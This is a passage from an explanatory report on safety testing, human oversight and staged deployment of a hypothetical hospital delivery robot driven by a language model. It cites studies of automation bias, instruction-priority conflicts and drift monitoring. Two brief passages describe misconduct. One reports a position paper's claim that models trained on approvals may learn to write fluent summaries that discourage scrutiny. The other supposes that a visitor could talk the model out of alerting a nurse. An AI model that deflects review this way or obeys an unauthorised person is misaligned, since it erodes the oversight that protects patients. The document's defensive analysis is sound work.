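Random scenarios are mostly uneventful. Subset simulation finds rare failures by splitting one very unlikely event into a chain of more likely ones. Let the measure of danger be the smallest gap between the invented robot and a person. The team runs 1,000 simulated deliveries and keeps the 100 with the smallest gaps. It makes small random changes to those 100, keeping only changes that leave the gap at least as small as the largest in the group, until it has 1,000 dangerous deliveries. Then it keeps the closest 100 again. Each round selects an event with a probability of about 1 in 10, given the previous one. If a collision appears at the sixth round, its probability is about

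0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 in 1,000,000

and the team has used about 5,500 runs instead of several million. The method needs a measure that shows when danger is getting closer. A gap in metres works well, but a tray goes either to the right patient or to the wrong one. For that hazard, the team could use the probability that the system gives to the wrong bed, as long as that probability rises before a mistake.

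*From Research to Practice* (Song, Nouri and colleagues, 2026) reports 12 open questions about testing automated driving, raised by 21 practitioners at a car maker. The two they rated highest, at 4.4 out of 5, were how testing should change for end-to-end systems, in which one network turns sensor data into driving, and how to argue that the testing of such systems is complete. The researchers selected 17 relevant studies from 1,389 search results. Sixteen of them generate dangerous scenarios, and only one addresses completeness.

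The practitioners valued scenarios at the edge of what physics allows, where a good system can barely avoid the crash and a weak one can't. They doubted that a camera would ever record some of the pixel changes that researchers use. But they took seriously a study that made a driving system fail with a printed T-shirt, because in their experience clothing colours had hidden pedestrians from the system. They also thought comparing two versions of a system on the same scenarios was promising. This is relevant to the robot's changing language model because a comparison can show what an update made worse, though not how safe the new version is.

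The practitioners' main difficulty was the number of possible scenarios. Ten factors with five settings each, such as lighting, floor and crowding, give almost 10 million combinations. A few dozen well-chosen scenarios can include every pair of settings but will miss most dangers that arise only when three or more settings combine. Tests that activate more of a network's neurons don't necessarily find more faults, so measuring neuron coverage doesn't solve this. Zheng and colleagues would instead count how many of the objects, relations and events in the symbolic record the tests have exercised. But the practitioners did not know how much coverage would be enough.

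### What formal proof can cover

A test samples cases, while a formal proof covers every case that its assumptions allow. The software for the invented robot's tray lock is small enough for a formal proof. Its inputs are whether the robot is at a bed, whether the scan shows a match, a mismatch or nothing, and whether an alarm is on. With the lock open or closed, that makes 2 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 24 situations. A program can check them all and prove that the lock never opens without a match. No number of clean tests gives the same certainty about the software. But the proof doesn't cover a scanner that reads the wrong wristband as a match, so the scanner still needs hundreds of trials.

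Engineers can also prove properties of small neural networks. One method calculates the range of values each neuron can take. If a lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and b between 0.1 and 0.3, then 2a − b always lies between 0.5 and 1.1. Repeating this calculation through the network can prove that no small change to an image alters the answer. Zheng and colleagues cite proofs of this kind for image networks. They also cite one that covers both an emergency braking controller, trained by reinforcement learning, and a model of the car's motion.

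The calculated ranges of neuron outputs become too wide in large networks. Suppose two neurons both output a, which can vary by 0.2, and a third subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0, but the calculation gives −0.2 to 0.2 because it treats the two outputs as unrelated. Splitting the range of a in half and calculating each half separately narrows the result to −0.1 to 0.1. A large network needs so many splits that the proof becomes impractical. Choosing what to prove is also a problem, since an image network can be provably stable and still wrong about what the image shows.

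Zheng and colleagues therefore aim proofs at the contracts, interfaces and generated code around a foundation model, and at the conversion of its output into symbols. Proofs of separate parts can be combined. If the invented robot's camera locates people to within 10 centimetres, and the control software keeps 30 centimetres from the recorded position, the real gap is at least 20 centimetres. However, the camera's accuracy comes from tests. If it holds in 99.9% of cases, the 20-centimetre gap is guaranteed only in those cases, so a proof about a whole robot still depends on statistics.

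### The debate over provable probabilistic safety

He, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems*, argue that engineers should make this dependence explicit. Nobody can prove that a car will never crash on real roads, and a clean record in simulation may understate the risk. They propose proving that the failure rate is below a threshold, then lowering the threshold as the system improves. Their example thresholds are 10⁻⁹ failures per flight hour for aircraft and 10⁻⁴ per item for robots that handle objects.

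Their plan divides the possible scenarios in two. Engineers prove that the system is safe in as many scenarios as they can, which for the invented robot might be those where everyone is visible and more than three metres away. For the rest, they must show that

observed failure rate + sampling error + robot gap + surroundings gap < θ

The observed rate comes from simulation. The robot gap is the difference in failure rate between the simulated robot and the real one, and the surroundings gap is the difference in failure rate between the simulated ward and the real one.

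Suppose the robot completes 12 million simulated instructions without a failure, and the team has proved none of the scenarios safe. By the rule of three, the sampling error is up to 2.5 × 10⁻⁷. The target is 2.74 × 10⁻⁷, so the team must show that both gaps together add no more than 0.24 × 10⁻⁷ to the failure rate, or about 1 in 42 million. Ten times as many simulated runs would relax this to about 1 in 4 million, but more simulation can't measure the gaps. Unless engineers can calculate the gaps from their causes, they still need the millions of real deliveries that simulation was supposed to replace.

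He and colleagues acknowledge that the gaps are hard to measure, because information about the real system is limited and its environment has too many variables. They suggest identifying separate sources of error in perception, decisions and control, and correcting the simulation where it differs most from reality. Their article is a research proposal and does not carry out the full proof for a working system.

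Other objections would remain even with a perfect simulation. As with conformal prediction, an average can hide a much higher risk for one group of patients. People also react to the robot, and somebody who wants early tablets will keep trying new stories, so no fixed distribution describes how people behave. In such cases, He and colleagues would assume the worst reasonable behaviour, which leaves engineers to decide what is reasonable. The word "provable" can also mislead, because the proof depends on how accurately the gaps were measured.

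He and colleagues differ from Zheng and colleagues mainly in how they describe the world. He and colleagues prefer simulations learned from data, because written assumptions that cover every rare case force the system to be extremely cautious. Zheng and colleagues prefer written records and contracts, which people can inspect and correct. The better choice depends on how rare the failure is. For a failure rate of 1 in 100, the hospital can check its simulator against a few hundred real trials with staff playing the patients. For a rate of 1 in 3.65 million, it can't run enough trials, so it should prove what it can about the lock and the brakes, test the other layers separately, and present the combined figure as an estimate that depends on the layers failing independently.

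## Users and human oversight

The safety estimate for the hypothetical delivery robot includes error rates for the model, the rule checker and the motion layer, but not for the people around the robot. A nurse may leave out a name, misread the screen or approve a wrong plan out of habit. Engineers can design for user robustness and measure it, but they first have to distinguish four kinds of failure.

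| Failure | Example from the invented hospital | What the team can measure |
|---|---|---|
| The user gives poor information | A nurse says "take her the lunch" and names nobody | How often the robot asks instead of guessing |
| The user misreads the answer | The screen shows "delivered" when the robot reaches the bed, and a nurse assumes that the patient has eaten | How many staff can say correctly what the robot did |
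| The user trusts the system too much | A nurse asks for bed 15 and approves a plan for bed 50 | How many deliberately wrong plans staff approve |
| The user goes outside its purpose | A visitor loads medicine from home and sends it to a patient | How many such requests the robot carries out, and how many ordinary ones it refuses |

A questionnaire about trust records how people feel, not how much they rely on a system. In an experiment from *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025), people choose before each medicine delivery whether to let a robot go alone or steer it themselves, so the researchers can observe reliance directly. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. A team needs to measure both rates, because a nurse who rejected all of a system's advice would never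 accept incorrect advice but would also reject the correct advice.

Tests of misuse need the same balance. Nakao and Takemoto paired their harmful instructions with harmless versions that kept the sentence structure and length but helped the patient. A robot that refuses both versions hasn't recognised the harm. A good safety record can also lead to misuse. *Simulation-based Testing of Foreseeable Misuse by the Driver* (2025) proposes testing for misuse in a driving simulator, and suggests that drivers are especially likely to misuse automation they believe is practically flawless.

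### When good advice doesn't reach the decision

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomly assigned 50 physicians to diagnose written cases using their usual reference sources, with or without a language model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports the trial's median scores as 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that chance could explain. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it.

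The physicians' answers therefore lacked most of what the model could have contributed. These scores don't show whether the physicians rejected good advice or asked the wrong questions. When the model worked alone, it received each complete case in writing, but a person using it has to decide what to type. In the ChatGPT Health experiment, a friend's reassuring remark was enough to change the advice.

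Scaraggi and colleagues cite an analysis of 370 experiments in which people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Worse results were more likely in decisions than in creative work, and more likely when the AI alone outperformed the person. A hospital therefore can't use a model's benchmark score to predict how well its staff will do with that model.

### How often people follow wrong advice

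Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when one should question it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan, all with 20 hours of training in using AI critically. They diagnosed six written cases, with the option of consulting recommendations from GPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations. Those physicians scored 73.3% and the others 84.9%, a difference of 14.0 points after adjustment. If the errors affected only the three flawed cases, the loss on those cases was about 28 points. Although using the model was optional, about 70% of each group did so, according to NEJM Clinician.

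Experience only partly protects users from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build confidence, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% with right suggestions to 19.8% with wrong ones among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

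Other studies find a much smaller effect. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports automation bias among pathologists at a rate of about 7%, and time pressure didn't make it more frequent, although the cases were few. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine recruited paid online participants with no stake in the task, and the evidence for automation bias was much weaker when experts did their real work. The mammography result doesn't fit this pattern, but the later suggestions in that study were wrong in 30% of cases, and a product with that error rate would probably not stay in use.

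The difficulty of checking may explain some of the variation. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more when they find an output harder to verify. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions and corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra effort. On the invented robot's screen, "reject" should therefore take one tap, like "approve", and the name on the tray should appear beside the name of the patient in the bed.

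A human reviewer may be a much weaker layer than a program. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), physicians who had the right answer kept it in 64.6% of the cases in which the model's advice was wrong. A reviewer who performed like this would reduce hazardous actions by a factor of about three, while the hospital expects in its plan that the rule checker will reduce them by a factor of 100. Comparing two names is easier than making a diagnosis, so nurses may do far better, but the team has to measure their performance.

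### Supervising a machine that moves

Drivers of partly automated cars have to watch the road and intervene when the car makes a mistake. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Awareness to Intent*, put 48 drivers in a simulator and exposed each to six silent failures, in which the car missed a hazard and gave no warning. Some drivers had a windshield display that showed boxes around the objects the car had detected, some had one that showed the car's planned path, and some had one that showed both. A control group had no display.

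Drivers failed to take over in 14.5% of the events, even though they had practised with one failure beforehand. The boxes raised drivers' situation awareness, and more aware drivers took over more often, but no display had a significant direct effect on takeovers. The groups were small, so the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The planned path raised trust by 15.5 points, and both displays together raised it by 20.8, although the car was heading for a hazard in every event. A hospital that used a trust survey to choose a screen for its robot could therefore choose the wrong design.

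The way a person intervenes also matters. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026), 24 drivers had to steer a simulated car away from a motorcyclist that the automation had failed to detect. In one mode the driver and the automation turned the wheel together, and in the other the driver took over by turning it. The harder the driver and the automation worked against each other, the less the driver felt that the car understood them. The drivers were all aged 23 to 36 and from one university community, so the researchers treat the result as preliminary. It suggests that when a nurse pushes the invented robot aside, its motors should give way at once.

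People can also believe a robot over another person. In *Who Should I Believe?* (2025), a family healthcare robot contradicted what a person remembered. Participants tended to follow the robot and usually assumed that the person had forgotten something. Many still followed it when they suspected a malfunction, and making the robot more transparent didn't change this. So if the delivery robot tells a patient that her tablets are due but she remembers taking them, it should call a nurse instead of repeating the claim.

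### Why a human in the loop is often weak

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that supervising AI weakens the abilities that supervision requires. Routine approvals make people stop reading what they approve. People who no longer do the work lose the skill to judge it, and those who only watch lose track of what the system is doing. Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation, because the operator ends up least prepared for the rare moment that needs a person.

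That moment can be rare, as in the invented ward. Suppose a nurse must approve every plan that passes the rule checker, and one hazardous plan gets through the checker every 100 days, or one in 100,000 approvals. A nurse who approves 50 plans a shift would see one every 2,000 shifts on average, or about nine years of work. During those years, the record would look the same whether or not the nurse read the plans.

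Oversight can also fail because the reviewer has no real chance to object. *From model failure to system harm* lists four things a clinician needs: knowledge, mental capacity, the authority to decide and an effective opportunity to intervene. For example, a nurse asked to approve a robot's delivery lacks the knowledge if the screen shows "bed 15" without the patient's name, and lacks the mental capacity if the request arrives during a resuscitation. The nurse lacks the authority if only a supervisor can cancel the delivery, and lacks the opportunity if the robot leaves before anyone answers.

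Mitchell and colleagues warn that developers may make this worse by training on approvals. A tired reviewer approves a fluent summary quickly, so the model learns to write fluent summaries that discourage questions. Theirs is a position paper with no experiment. To the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines, they answer that a search engine returns results for people to assess, while an agent takes actions that people have to authorise as it works. That difference is real, but it doesn't show how fast or how much skills decline, and the studies with smaller effects are a reason not to assume the worst.

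One remedy from Mitchell and colleagues can measure the problem directly. The hospital could mix deliberately wrong plans in with the real ones, say one in every 100, or ten a day, and make sure that the robot can't carry them out. If nurses reject all 300 in a month, the rule of three puts their miss rate below 1%. But at that rate planted errors are 1,000 times more common than real ones, which may itself keep nurses alert, so the result may hold only while the planting continues. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest tracking whether review times fall while approval rates stay the same. Both methods monitor staff, and managers could misuse the data to rate individual nurses.

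### Matching review to risk

Human oversight can take several forms. With a human in the loop, the system acts only after a person approves. With a human on the loop, the system acts while a person watches and can stop it. In the lightest form, the system acts alone and people check its records afterwards. No team can sustain prior approval for every action, so it has to choose which actions require it.

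*Governed AI-Assisted Engineering* (Kang, 2026) describes a fixed procedure for reviewing the work of AI agents that write software for banks. It assigns each task to one of three levels of review according to the task's regulatory impact, how directly it affects customers, whether the bank can undo it and how sensitive the data are. A task can move to lighter review only after at least 20 consecutive clean releases, with no anomalies, a rejection rate below 5% and approval from compliance staff. A single anomaly immediately returns it to stricter review.

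The invented robot could use the same principle. The numbers of requests are assumptions.

| Request | Requests a day | Review |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, or food for a patient on a restricted diet | 100 | A nurse approves before the robot leaves |
| Other meals | 250 | The nurse sees the delivery on a screen and can stop it |
| Blankets, water jugs and post | 650 | Staff check a sample of the records each week |

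If each approval takes 15 seconds, approving all 1,000 requests would take more than four hours of nursing time a day, while approving only the first group would take 25 minutes. The software should assign each request to a group using the tray's label and the diet list, because a language model that misunderstood the request could also misjudge its risk.

Kang's estimate that graduated review keeps 84% to 97% of the agents' speed comes from a calculation, not a trial. The published procedure is meant to send uncertain cases to the strictest review, but three earlier rules can assign a task to the middle level before the procedure checks for uncertainty. The hospital should first check whether the label and the diet list are readable and up to date, and require a nurse's approval if they aren't.

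### Designs that help, and what they cost

**Asking for missing information.** Models don't reliably point out problems with a request. *ConInstruct* (2025) found that models were good at detecting contradictory instructions when asked to, but often answered without mentioning them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an old model, acknowledged the contradiction in 32.0% of responses when there were one or two conflicts and in 64.0% when there were five or six. Conventional software should therefore require a patient, an item and a time for every delivery, and ask for whatever is missing. The hospital's requirements allow the robot to ask people to repeat themselves in 1 of 10 requests, which would take up to 17 minutes a day at ten seconds each. *ConInstruct* didn't test whether asking for missing information reduces users' mistakes, so the hospital would need its own trial to measure the benefit.

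Chanda and colleagues had 46 physicians answer dermatology questions, first alone and then with an answer and cited sources from a language model. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Physicians who had been wrong adopted correct advice in 76.9% of cases when they judged that a source supported it, and in 34.0% when they didn't. But wrong advice was also more convincing when a source seemed to support it. Physicians who had been right resisted it in only 34.8% of those cases, compared with 92% when no source seemed to support it. This last comparison rests on 48 decisions, and the researchers did not assign the supporting sources at random, so questions with misleading sources may have been harder.

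Explanations can have the same drawback. *From model failure to system harm* cites a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which biased AI advice lowered accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and image-based explanations did not significantly reduce the loss. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), where the AI was right 75% of the time, a richer display raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 67.8% to 77.4%, but it also raised the share of wrong advice they followed from 56.2% to 64.6%. Over 100 decisions, people would follow about 7.2 more pieces of correct advice and 2.1 more pieces of wrong advice. The display therefore does more harm than good if following wrong advice is more than 3.4 times as harmful as rejecting correct advice, which is surely true of giving the wrong medicine. The hypothetical robot should show facts that a nurse can check at a glance, such as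 the name on the tray, instead of a paragraph defending its plan.

**Showing uncertainty.** *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial in which 72 physicians could consult ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, three of them with planted errors. One group also received the model's general accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings by three models from different families. That group scored 7.6 points higher (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial can't show which cue helped, because the group received both. The method needs three extra model ratings for each answer, and if all three models share an error, a green light could make physicians more likely to accept it.

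**Requiring a first human judgement.** People who decide before they receive advice have something to compare it with. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* found that accuracy in face matching fell steeply when the AI was wrong, and cites preliminary evidence that deciding independently first reduces over-reliance. Results elsewhere are mixed. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study had all written down an answer first, but they still abandoned a correct one in 15 of the 23 cases in which a source seemed to support wrong advice. The pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* were reluctant to change their first assessment even when the AI was right.

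*Beyond AI advice* (2026) proposes combining independent human and AI judgements instead of giving people advice. In the invented hospital, a nurse could tap the patient's bed before the robot displays its plan, and software could compare the two. If the nurse taps the wrong bed once in 200 requests and the model picks the wrong bed once in 1,000, both would be wrong once in 200,000, provided the errors are independent. The errors aren't independent when the nurse has the wrong patient in mind, because the spoken request and the tap then contain the same mistake. The wristband scanner can still catch the mistake if the tray has the right label. The extra tap takes time, so the hospital might require it only for medicine.

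**Limiting the number of prompts.** Mitchell and colleagues suggest grouping related approvals, letting software check whatever needs no judgement, and stating in advance what the system may do alone. They argue that this reduces fatigue, but give no figure for how many errors it prevents. But a nurse who approves 20 grouped deliveries with one tap may miss one that is wrong, so medicine deliveries should be approved individually.

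**Training.** The 20-hour course didn't stop the physicians in Pakistan from following wrong advice, but everyone in the trial had taken it, so nobody knows how much worse they would have done without it. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* mentions work suggesting that AI helps physicians more when they have had such training. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend that people regularly do the work without AI. On the ward, nurses could hand out one round of trays a week themselves. This takes extra time, but somebody will still know how to do it when the robot breaks down.

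### When a patient, a nurse and a visitor disagree

Suppose Mrs Lind must not eat before a scan this afternoon, so her nurse has told the robot to hold her lunch until afterwards. At noon Mrs Lind asks for the tray, and her visiting son says, "The nurse just told me she can eat." The language model receives all three instructions as text.

Models often fail to follow the instruction that should take priority. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested conflicts among instructions with up to 12 levels of authority, and leading models resolved only about 40% correctly. The order of the instructions can matter more than their source. *Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) found that models followed the first of two conflicting lines in one message 72% to 95% of the time, depending on the model and its settings. When the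 lines arrived in separate messages, models followed the first only 23% to 63% of the time. When a policy placed at the start conflicted with later lines, every Qwen model usually followed the later lines, while gpt-oss usually followed the policy. If the hospital wrote "nurses come first" into the robot's instructions, a change of model could change whether the robot follows that rule.

The ranking therefore belongs in conventional software. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) tests agents that serve several people on identity, authority, disclosure and coordination, and compares rules written into the prompt with a gate outside the model. For the invented robot, identity comes from a staff badge or a patient's wristband, and anyone without either counts as a visitor. Authority depends on the subject:

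| Subject | Who decides | What the others can do |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, and food before a procedure | The responsible nurse | Ask, and the robot passes the request on |
| Whether to accept a tray | The patient | The nurse can talk to the patient, but the robot doesn't insist |
| The order of routine deliveries | Ward staff, from a list of approved rules | Ask which rule applies |
| Stopping the robot | Anyone | – |

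The son's report doesn't count as the nurse's permission, so the tray stays locked. The robot tells Mrs Lind that her nurse has asked it to wait and that it has called the nurse. It doesn't mention the scan in front of her son, because she may not want him to know. If the nurse doesn't answer within five minutes, the robot calls a colleague. If two nurses give opposite orders about the same tray, the table doesn't rank one above the other, so the robot keeps the tray locked and calls the nurse in charge of the ward.

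*LUDIUS* (2026), a benchmark for household robots, sets a similar standard. When two residents want different things, or a request breaks a safety rule, the robot has to name the people or the rule affected and then propose a compromise, an order or a refusal. It fails if it just carries out the request. *Designing for Disagreement* (2026) applies the idea to a guide robot in a busy station. Staff choose a priority rule from an approved list, such as urgent needs first, and the robot announces the rule to the people waiting. A tourist who tries to change the rule learns that only staff can. The example is illustrative, and nobody has measured how travellers react.

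The team can test the arrangement by trying all six orders of the three instructions with ten wordings of the son's claim, for 60 runs. In each run, the tray must stay locked and the nurse must receive a call. The software that keeps the tray locked should also place the call, because the son might persuade the model not to.

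## Release, updates and changes in the surroundings

Before release, the hypothetical delivery robot has been tested only in situations its team arranged. On working wards it encounters requests worded in new ways, crowded corridors and hurried staff, and over the following months the wards, the people and the model itself change. The team therefore introduces the robot in stages and decides beforehand what would lead it to stop or reverse the rollout.

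### Silent running

The first stage is silent running, also called shadow mode. For ten days, the robot's model could plan a delivery for every request while porters keep making the deliveries and nobody acts on its plans.

A silent run can expose faults that tests on stored data miss. *Artificial intelligence for vascular minimally invasive surgery* cites a study by Kwong and colleagues, in which a medical model's AUROC fell from 0.90 during development to 0.50 in its first silent run. AUROC is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a patient with a condition than to one without it, so 0.50 is no better than guessing. After repairs, the model reached 0.85 and 0.91 on two further silent datasets.

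Silent running can't show how people react to a system, for example whether they bypass a scanner or approve a wrong plan. But a system can run openly for some staff and silently for others. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes how Penda Health, a primary care provider in Nairobi, did this with a language model that sends alerts to clinicians. Half of the clinicians received the alerts. For the other half, the software only logged them, so Penda could compare the two groups in the same situations.

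The people who judge a system's test results have often built it and want to release it. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes a team that set its criteria for taking a monitor out of silent mode before anyone read the data. The monitor could go live if it showed no unrepaired pattern of false alarms, cost little to run, and had either caught one real fault or raised no alarms. A monitor that had never caught a fault could therefore pass, which the team accepted because changing one setting would return it to silent mode.

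Switching a robot back to its previous version can't undo an injury, so the hospital needs stronger evidence before release. It might require at most four hazardous plans in 10,000 silent requests. With four, the 95% upper bound on the rate of hazardous plans would be about 9.2 in 10,000, just inside the limit of 1 in 1,000. A program could compare each plan with the porter's delivery record, and people could judge the mismatches and a random sample of the matches.

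### Widening by stages

*Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes how Duke University's health system released Scout in stages. Scout uses language models to answer a clinician's questions about one patient's record and cites a source for every claim. Duke started with a randomised trial in seven specialties, in which Scout cut the time per task by 37.6% and its answers were no less accurate, within a margin set in advance. A limited launch overlapped the trial and began with 213 staff who already knew the developers. After a security review, Duke opened Scout to 8,306 accounts in July 2026, on condition that each user first took a short course. Weekly users rose from 317 to 1,299 in two weeks.

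Two defects were found before the wide launch. Clinicians testing a discharge summary found that the model sometimes misread written doses and added them up wrongly. The results looked plausible, so only reviewers who knew how clinicians write notes could spot the error. The developers instructed the model to copy medication details word for word and not to calculate doses, first in that task and later for all users. They also found that when a search component failed midway, Scout could still answer without evidence, because the evidence check ran too early. They moved the check to just before the final answer and added two tests that run before every deployment.

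For the hypothetical robot, the stages might look like this:

| Stage | What the robot does | To move on | To go back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent, 10 days | Plans every request while porters deliver | At most 4 hazardous plans in 10,000 | – |
| Ward 3, 30 days | Delivers blankets and post with a porter beside it | No contact with a person, no blocked exit | Either event |
| Ward 3, 60 days | Adds meals and medicine | Nurses bypass the scanner in under 1% of deliveries | A tray reaches the wrong patient |
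| Wards 3 to 6 | Makes all deliveries | – | The same events, or an alarm from monitoring |

These stages catch only common failures. At about 160 deliveries of blankets and post a day, 30 days without contact supports a claim of at most 1 contact in 1,600 deliveries, which is far from the safety target. Keeping the robot on one ward also limits how many people a fault can reach. *A Generative AI-Driven Reliability Layer for Action-Oriented Disaster Resilience* (Lim, 2026) applies the same idea to disaster warnings, with a cap on how many people a message can reach and a time window for reversing it.

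The robot should have separate warning and stop thresholds, as *High Time for Pathology AI* recommends, so that a warning starts an investigation and a threat to safety suspends the system. Until the last stage has run for some time, the hospital also has to keep enough porters on the rota to take over the robot's work again.

### What to record when nobody knows the right answer

Engineers know the right answer to each test case, but once the robot is on the ward, nobody checks most of its responses. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of change. In data drift, the inputs change, as when patients start wearing masks. In concept drift, the right response to the same input changes, for example because a new rule requires a nurse's approval for soft diets. In label drift, the mix of outputs changes, as when the robot suddenly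 calls nurses twice as often. Teams can detect data drift and label drift without knowing the right answers, so they use them as proxies for errors. Neither would reveal the new diet rule, because patients would keep asking for the same meals and the robot would keep bringing them.

The team first needs a record of each decision. *A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard called MedLog with nine fields: header, model, user, target, inputs, internal artifacts, outputs, outcomes and feedback. For the invented robot, the target is the patient, the internal artifacts include the rejected plans, and the outcome is the scanner's result. MedLog writes the first part of each record before the model answers, so a failed call still leaves a partial record.

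The hospital also has to keep the records long enough. In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, a study of monitoring for chest X-ray software, the system deleted its raw data after 30 days. The researchers collected one site's data too late, so they could report two of the kinds of monitoring only for the other site.

Useful signals include how often people correct the system, how consistent its retrieved documents are, and how error rates differ between groups, according to *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026). The robot's team could count how often nurses change a plan and how often the scanner finds a mismatch. These signals miss errors that no person or device notices, so the team also needs to check a random sample. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* proposes having radiologists re-read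 some of the X-rays that the software called normal, because people report few incidents with medical devices.

*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which only 9% of AI health tools registered with the FDA included a plan for monitoring after release.

### Detecting a rising error rate

Suppose the hypothetical robot misunderstands 2% of requests and nurses review 50 random requests a day. If new staff who speak differently arrive and the rate rises to 4%, the nurses will find an average of two errors a day instead of one, which is easy to mistake for chance.

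A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up such small pieces of evidence. After each reviewed request, the score S changes by a step W:

S(n) = max(0, S(n − 1) + W)

An error adds W = ln(0.04/0.02) = 0.693 to the running total S, and a correct result adds W = ln(0.96/0.98) = −0.0206. W is the log of how many times more likely the result is at a 4% error rate than at a 2% rate. S never falls below 0, so a long good period can't offset later errors. The team raises an alarm when S reaches a threshold h. *SUrvival Control Chart EStimation Software in R* (2023) describes this chart for detecting a rise in a hospital's failure rate.

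A higher threshold means fewer false alarms but a longer delay. On average, at least e^h cases pass between false alarms, according to *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (2019). To guarantee 10,000 cases, or 200 days of reviews, the team would set h = ln 10,000 = 9.2. Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, gives the approximate delay as h/D, where D is the average evidence from one case after the change:

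D = 0.04 × 0.693 − 0.96 × 0.0206 = 0.0079

The alarm would take about 9.2/0.0079, or 1,160 reviewed requests, which is 23 days.

The guarantee is far too cautious here, since a closer calculation gives about two million cases between false alarms at h = 9.2. Lowering the threshold to 4 gives one false alarm in about 10,000 cases and shortens the delay to about 410 reviewed requests, or eight days. In that time the robot misunderstands about 330 requests instead of 165. The table uses h = 4 throughout.

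| What doubles | Cases checked a day | Average delay | Average time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misunderstood requests, 2% to 4% | 50 | 8 days | 200 days |
| Misunderstood requests, 2% to 4% | 200 | 2 days | 50 days |
| Hazardous plans, 1 to 2 in 1,000 | 50 | 5½ months | 11 years |
| Hazardous plans, 1 to 2 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 8 days | 200 days |

Human review is too slow for rare hazards. The rule checker examines all 1,000 plans a day, so counting its rejections gives the delay in the last row, but only for hazards its rules cover.

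Simpler methods for detecting change can be much worse. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) tested the common practice of repeating a significance test on recent data whenever a new result arrives. This practice raised a false alarm on 75% of data streams in which nothing had changed, because each repetition is another chance of a false alarm.

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) combines a few human labels with labels from a second model to reduce human effort. In a question-answering test, the error rate passed its limit at step 280. The method raised the alarm at about step 500, only about 30 steps before the competing method.

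Using a second model as the reviewer brings its own risks, because the reviewer can change too. Li has the reviewer re-score a fixed set of human-labelled cases, so any shift in their scores must come from the reviewer. In 60 out of 60 runs, this method traced a silent version change to the reviewing model and not to the product. Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (*When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*, 2026) add that clinicians should review fresh cases as well, because old ones can't show whether the reviewer still works for today's patients.

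### When the model changes

Since the safety evidence covers only one version, a new model is a hazard even if it is better on average. A document with old room numbers that a clerk adds to the index is also a hazard, and so is an edited instruction. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite an audit of AI tools that write clinical notes, in which a model judged possible errors. Changing only that model's instructions raised the share it confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%.

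Version pinning means calling one named, fixed version of a model instead of whichever is newest. Pinning the model alone is not enough, and *Metrological and Algorithmic Traceability of Machine Learning in Laboratory Medicine* also calls for a record of the data and software behind each release. For the invented robot, one release number should cover the language model, its instructions, the document index, the speech recogniser and the checker's rules, so that engineers can restore them together.

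A supplier can still retire a pinned version. If retesting takes six weeks and the contract promises four weeks' notice, the hospital will have no approved model for two weeks. It could run a downloadable model on its own computers, but in Nakao and Takemoto's simulated patient room such models violated medical ethics about three times as often as proprietary ones.

In regression tests, the team should compare the old and new versions case by case as well as in total. If each version fails on 3 of 3,000 requests, the totals match, but the new version's failures might all involve patients who slur their words. According to *PRIME 2.0*, a checklist for AI in heart imaging, a team that refines a model should repeat every test it ran before the first release.

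A repair may work only on the old cases, so Abou Mrad and colleagues want release decisions to be based on cases that were not used to choose the new version. They also want the conditions for returning to the previous version to be set in advance.

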